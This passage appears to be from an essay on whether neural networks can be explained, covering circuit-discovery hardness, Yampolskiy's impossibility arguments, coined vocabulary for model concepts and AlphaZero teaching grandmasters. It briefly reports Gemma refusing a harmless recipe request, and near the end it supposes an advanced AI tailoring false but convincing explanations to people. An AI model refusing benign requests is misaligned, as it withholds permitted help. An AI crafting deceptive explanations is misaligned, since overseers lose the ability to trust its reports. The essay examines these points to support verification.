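Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible, because researchers can describe each unit without knowing what the units do together. If 10,000 units in one layer can each affect 10,000 in a later one, there are 100 million possible influences between them, and each could matter for some texts and not for others. Knowing that one unit stands for Texas and another promotes "Austin" does not tell us whether the first caused the model's answer. With clean units, researchers would not have to separate the parts first, but they would still have to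 trace the circuits. Results like Paulo and Belrose's would also be less troubling, since a network's own units do not change from one analysis to the next.

Fully understanding the mechanisms of networks is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The reasons are largely practical. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people need to check the activations directly. When a model does something harmful, investigators want to know what led to it. Attribution graphs and interventions have worked best on questions like these, which concern one action or one kind of behaviour.

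### How the findings bear on the black-box thesis

Nobody has come close to explaining everything that a large language model computes. But at least one individual output has now been explained, because Lindsey and colleagues identified some of the causes of the answer "Austin" and correctly predicted what would happen if they changed them. This does not count as an explanation if an explanation must list every cause, but few explanations in biology would meet that standard either.

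The evidence bears less directly on the claim that human beings could never explain such networks. Many of the failures came from defects in the methods, such as ignoring attention, rather than from the limits of human understanding. The reports of readable units count against the idea that everything inside a network is too alien for human concepts. However, the number of active units grows with the size of the model, so a full explanation may be too long for people to grasp even if they can understand each part. Reading a million one-line descriptions at ten seconds each would take nearly four months without a break, and those descriptions would not cover the connections between units.

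Failed searches are poor evidence that no explanation exists, especially when the methods have known gaps. A search can fail even when the network has a short explanation. Successful explanations refute the claim only for the outputs and behaviours they cover, and researchers chose many of those because the method had worked on them.

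## Is there proof that some networks have no usable explanation?

A proof that a network has no usable explanation would be better evidence than a failed search for an explanation, and several writers offer such a proof. But "no usable explanation" can mean that no explanation exists, that nobody could find one in a reasonable time, or that no person could understand one. A proof of one of these claims need not support the others. For example, the full calculation behind a mammogram's grade exists, and a computer can produce it in seconds, but no person could understand it. A circuit of ten units would be easy to understand, but finding it in a large network might take longer than anyone has.

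### Must a short explanation lose something?

Yampolskiy argues that an explanation of a complicated decision is either useless or inaccurate. A list of all the weights is accurate but useless, because it is only a copy of the model. Anything shorter leaves something out, which makes it inaccurate. Suppose a network uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage, and the bank cites the two most important. The other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

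Yampolskiy uses a theorem about data compression to argue that some decisions cannot have an explanation that is both short and accurate. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four with two digits, two with one digit and the empty string. No method can therefore give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same is true for every length N, since there are 2ᴺ strings of that length and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. Most strings can't be shortened by much. Of the 1,048,576 strings with 20 digits, at most 2,047 (about 1 in 512) can have a code of ten digits or fewer.

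The theorem is certain, but it doesn't establish whether trained networks resemble the strings that cannot be shortened. If the 100 facts about a mortgage applicant are all answers to yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible applicants, or about 10³⁰. A table of the bank's decisions would need one digit for each. If the bank had decided by tossing a coin for every possible applicant, almost certainly no description of its decisions would be much shorter than the table. But a network with a million weights of 32 digits each takes up 32 million digits. Any function that such a network can compute is therefore described by the network itself, which is about 10²² times shorter than the function's table.

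Some networks' weights might be impossible to shorten any further, but others clearly can be shortened. The clock-arithmetic network mostly follows one short formula, and its weights can be compressed without losing a single digit. A short program can list the sums, generate the random starting weights from one stored number and repeat the training. If the computer does the arithmetic in the same order each time, this produces exactly the same weights. Yet someone who read the program would learn nothing about the circles on which the network places its numbers. The formula explains how the network adds, although nobody could recover every digit of the weights from it. Compressing the weights perfectly is therefore neither necessary nor enough to explain a network.

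An explanation can also omit something and still be accurate, although Yampolskiy treats such an explanation as inaccurate. Suppose the bank approves every applicant with a score above 50. One applicant's income adds 60 to her score and her savings add 30, while each of the other 98 facts can raise or lower it by at most 0.3. Together those facts can lower her score by at most 29.4, so it is at least 60.6. The statement "her income and savings were enough, whatever the other facts were" is short and true.

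Not every decision has an explanation of this kind. If a bank approves applicants who answer "yes" to an odd number of the 100 questions, changing any one answer reverses the decision, so no 99 answers are enough to settle it. This rule is short, so we can still explain the decision by stating the rule and counting the "yes" answers. The troublesome networks would have both a long rule and decisions that depend on almost every fact. The counting argument shows that most mathematically possible functions are like this, but not that training has ever produced one.

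Yampolskiy considers an AI system that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. That may be a drawback, but its size depends on how often the best decision has no short explanation, which we can't infer from the theorem.

### Does Gödel's theorem apply?

Yampolskiy's second argument starts from the idea that a perfect explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program could explain its queen sacrifice by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. If we match decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, it seems to follow that some decisions have no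 explanation.

But a proof that a decision was correct doesn't explain why a network made it. A chess network might sacrifice its queen because the position resembles others in which this worked, without having calculated the checkmate. Conversely, if a network answers "true" to a mathematical statement that nobody can prove, we can still derive its output from the weights and the input, because the network's calculation has a finite number of steps. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this derivation. Yampolskiy grants that translating decisions into mathematical statements may not preserve their meaning, and this is enough to undermine the argument.

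A third argument, from Yampolskiy, is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so there could be minds with many more, and no human could ever fully understand them. But the number of states is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. An odometer with enough wheels would have more states than a human brain, yet anyone who has seen one wheel push the next one forward understands how it works without having to picture each state.

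### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

These arguments do not rule out short explanations of real networks, but a short explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation it takes to find circuits. Their results are about multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Language models contain such networks.

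They define a series of "queries", which are precise requests that a researcher might make about a network. One asks for a sufficient circuit, a set of at most k units that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. In the absolute-value network with the input −3, the second hidden unit is sufficient, together with the input and output units. Another query asks for a set of at most k units whose removal changes the output. Here are four of the queries and what Adolfi and colleagues found:

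| Query | What the researcher wants | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most k units that give the network's output on their own | Hard | Harder still |
| Ablation | At most k units whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | Any number of units that give the network's output on their own, and one unit among them that they cannot do without | Fast | Unknown |
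| Concept neurons | At least k units that respond strongly to one list of inputs and not to another | Fast | Unknown |

An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If the time grows with the cube of the size, for example, doubling the network multiplies the time by eight. Trying every possible circuit isn't fast, because each additional unit doubles the number of circuits. With 100 units and a billion tries per second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.

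"Hard" in the table means NP-hard. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give us fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, and people have searched for those for decades without finding any. Most computer scientists believe that none exist, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved it, and the hardness results rule out fast algorithms only if it is true.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), shows why small circuits are hard to find. Deciding whether a party includes k guests who all know each other is NP-hard if k can be any number. For k = 4, we can build a network with one unit for each guest, one for each pair of guests who know each other, an input unit and an output unit. A pair's unit responds only if the units of both guests are present, and the output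 unit responds only if at least six pairs do. Four guests who all know each other form six pairs, so they provide a sufficient circuit of 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 units. A 12-unit circuit exists only if there are four such guests, because any other six pairs involve at least five guests and so need more units. Anyone who could quickly find small circuits in every network could therefore quickly solve the party problem.

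For a single input, we can at least check a proposed circuit by running it. Adolfi and colleagues also show how to translate this version of the problem into a standard logic puzzle, which existing software often solves well in practice. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking it is difficult, because we have to rule out failure on every input. This is why we marked it "harder still" in the table. This difficulty also helps explain why researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches the network on their test examples but fails on others.

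Adolfi and colleagues prove, under another widely believed conjecture, that finding a sufficient circuit remains hard even when the circuit is small. Some other hard problems become manageable when the solution is small. If the search took 2ᵏ × n² steps for a circuit of k units in a network of n, then finding ten units among 1,000 would take about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. The proof rules out any formula of this type, whatever function of k replaces 2ᵏ. Trying every set of ten units among 1,000 would mean checking more than 10²³ sets. Keeping the network shallow, or its weights small, does not help either.

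Settling for a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't help much. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within, say, five units of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. A fast algorithm that makes random choices also can't find the smallest circuit with high probability in every network. These results leave open whether a fast algorithm could always find a circuit at most three times as large as necessary, which might be good enough for many purposes.

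### What can researchers find quickly?

Finding concept neurons is easy, because researchers only have to run the network on both lists of inputs and compare the activations. Quasi-minimal circuits are also easy to find. If researchers remove a network's units one by one until none are left, the output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so the removal of some unit must break the network. If the network still works with half of the units gone, there is a breaking point in the second half of the sequence; otherwise there is one in the first half. By repeatedly halving the range, researchers can find a breaking point among 1,000 units in about ten tests.

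The circuit they get this way may contain a lot of unnecessary units. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The network has six parts. The first copies x₂, the second and third both copy x₁, the fourth and fifth both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth is always 0. The network combines all six with XOR. The duplicates cancel out, so the output is always x₂. Four different circuits give this output:

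| Parts kept | What we know about the circuit | What is still wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Removing part 1 breaks it | The other four parts are unnecessary |
| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 2 and 3 can go together |
| 2, 4 | Removing any part or parts breaks it | A smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| 1 | No smaller circuit works | Nothing |

Only the first circuit is merely quasi-minimal. The number of tests needed to find a circuit of the second kind can grow with the square of the network's size, up to about a million tests for a network with 1,000 parts.

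Adolfi and colleagues use the difference between these circuits to explain the mixed record of a popular automatic method, which checks components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the output. The method is fast, so it probably can't solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. It is therefore likely to find circuits that work but contain unnecessary parts.

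Hadad and colleagues also used a stricter test. Most researchers check a circuit on a sample of inputs. This test uses software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's for every possible small change to an image, which covers infinitely many images. Circuits that had passed only the usual checks could fail after a tiny change. The experiments were on standard image networks that researchers use to test such software, so we don't yet know whether the method can work for large language models.

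### Are trained networks among the hard cases?

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some networks, such as the party network for a hard enough guest list. But somebody built the party network by hand to encode a puzzle. Training might produce networks with a more regular structure, in which small circuits are easier to find.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree with each other, and many of the circuits they find are unfaithful to the network. We would expect these failures if the problem were hard for trained networks too, but also if the methods were not very good yet, so I would not put much weight on this evidence. The clock-arithmetic networks show that some trained networks have a structure that people can find, although these networks are tiny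 and their task has a neat mathematical solution.

The hardness results are also about finding small circuits with a guarantee, and we can often explain something without such a guarantee. Doctors can explain an illness without finding the smallest possible set of causes. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues identified a cause of the answer "Austin" without proving that they had found the smallest set of features responsible.

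Adolfi and colleagues show that, for some networks, nobody can count on finding the smallest sufficient circuit in a reasonable time. Their results don't suggest that explanations don't exist. The entire network is always a sufficient circuit, so a smallest one must exist too, and an exhaustive search would eventually find it.

### What if a network uses concepts that people lack?

A circuit can be small and easy to find but still make no sense to us if it relies on a feature we have no word for. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37 of a game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The program may have relied on a pattern that no human player had thought of.

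Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend inventing new words for such patterns. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, even where they seem to agree. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give the unit's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

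Hewitt and colleagues also tested a way to teach a language model new words. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, so they added a word with its own list and trained only those numbers. In one experiment, they wanted a word for answers that Google's Gemma model would score highly. They had Gemma write several answers to each request and score them, then trained the new word on the best and worst answers. When they asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma's average score for its own answers was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, the model refused to provide one, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest.

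The difference between 3.8 and 3.2 is small, and as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, being able to use a word is not the same as knowing what it means. We learn what Gemma treats as a good answer, for example that it disfavors refusals, by reading the answers, and we can say it in ordinary English. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description can be long enough, but they reply that long descriptions are impractical. Without the word "house", we would have to explain what we meant every time, and we couldn't form words like "courthouse". That is a good reason to coin new words, but their title makes a much stronger claim.

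### What did chess grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

The best evidence on whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that they could read many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although it was not trained on any human games.

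Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. They compared the line of play it preferred with worse ones and searched for a pattern of activations v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ for those in a worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. They chose the pattern whose numbers had the smallest total size, in order to leave out irrelevant units.

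This produced many candidate concepts, including some that were familiar and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions involving it. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because these concepts fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's own.

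Finally, they tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. The 2023 version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted a set of puzzles, usually four for each of three concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

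| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, which allows White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and correctly explained what it provoked. The grandmaster's score on puzzles involving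 this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

Four players and about 100 answers are not much evidence, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Schut and colleagues also mention that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. To rule this out, some players would have to study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The researchers also selected concepts that another network could learn, so we learn little about the ones they discarded. Still, if the players did learn these concepts, then people can learn at least some of the concepts that a network uses and they don't yet know.

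The players learned from examples, without a description in words. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to describe, and could say only that one roughly involved manoeuvres across the whole board. If a grandmaster can now predict AlphaZero's moves but can't say why they work, this looks like Lipton's case of the person who learns a machine by adjusting a lever. The comment about the bishop suggests that the players could say why in some cases.

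### Can AI systems do the explaining?

AI systems already help to explain networks, for example by writing descriptions of thousands of units. Yampolskiy doubts that this solves the basic problem. He argues that a second AI system could receive a copy of the first one's weights, but would then have just as much trouble explaining the decisions they produce. He concludes that an explanation from one AI to another is either inaccurate or tied to how a particular system stores information.

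That conclusion is too pessimistic, because besides copying a network, an AI system can run experiments on it, as human researchers do, and can run far more of them. Many copies of a language model could also read the descriptions of a million units and look for connections between them far faster than a person could. If a short explanation exists and people have missed it for lack of time, AI systems may well find it.

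The hardness proofs in the 2024 paper by Adolfi and colleagues apply to every method of finding circuits, whether people or machines carry it out. If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligent system running on ordinary computers could not quickly find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network, though it might still do so in every network that anyone cares about.

AI systems might also make explanations easier to learn, as AlphaZero's puzzles may have done for the grandmasters. But a system that can predict what people find convincing could make a false explanation look good. Yampolskiy warns that advanced AI could tailor such explanations to a person's abilities and beliefs, as parents do when they tell small children that a stork brings babies.

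We can sometimes check an explanation without trusting the system that wrote it. To test the claim that ten units are sufficient for a certain output, we can remove the others and see whether the output changes. To test the claim that a unit stands for Texas, we can check it on new sentences. These tests don't depend on how the system found the explanation, and a person can understand the results.

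A claim about everything a network does is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system generates an explanation that a network approves loans according to income and savings, but the explanation leaves out an exception that affects one application in a million. If we test the explanation on 1,000 random applications, we have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the exception. Software like that of Hadad and colleagues could in principle prove that no exceptions exist within a certain range of inputs. We would then know that the explanation was right without following the proof, as with the four-colour theorem.
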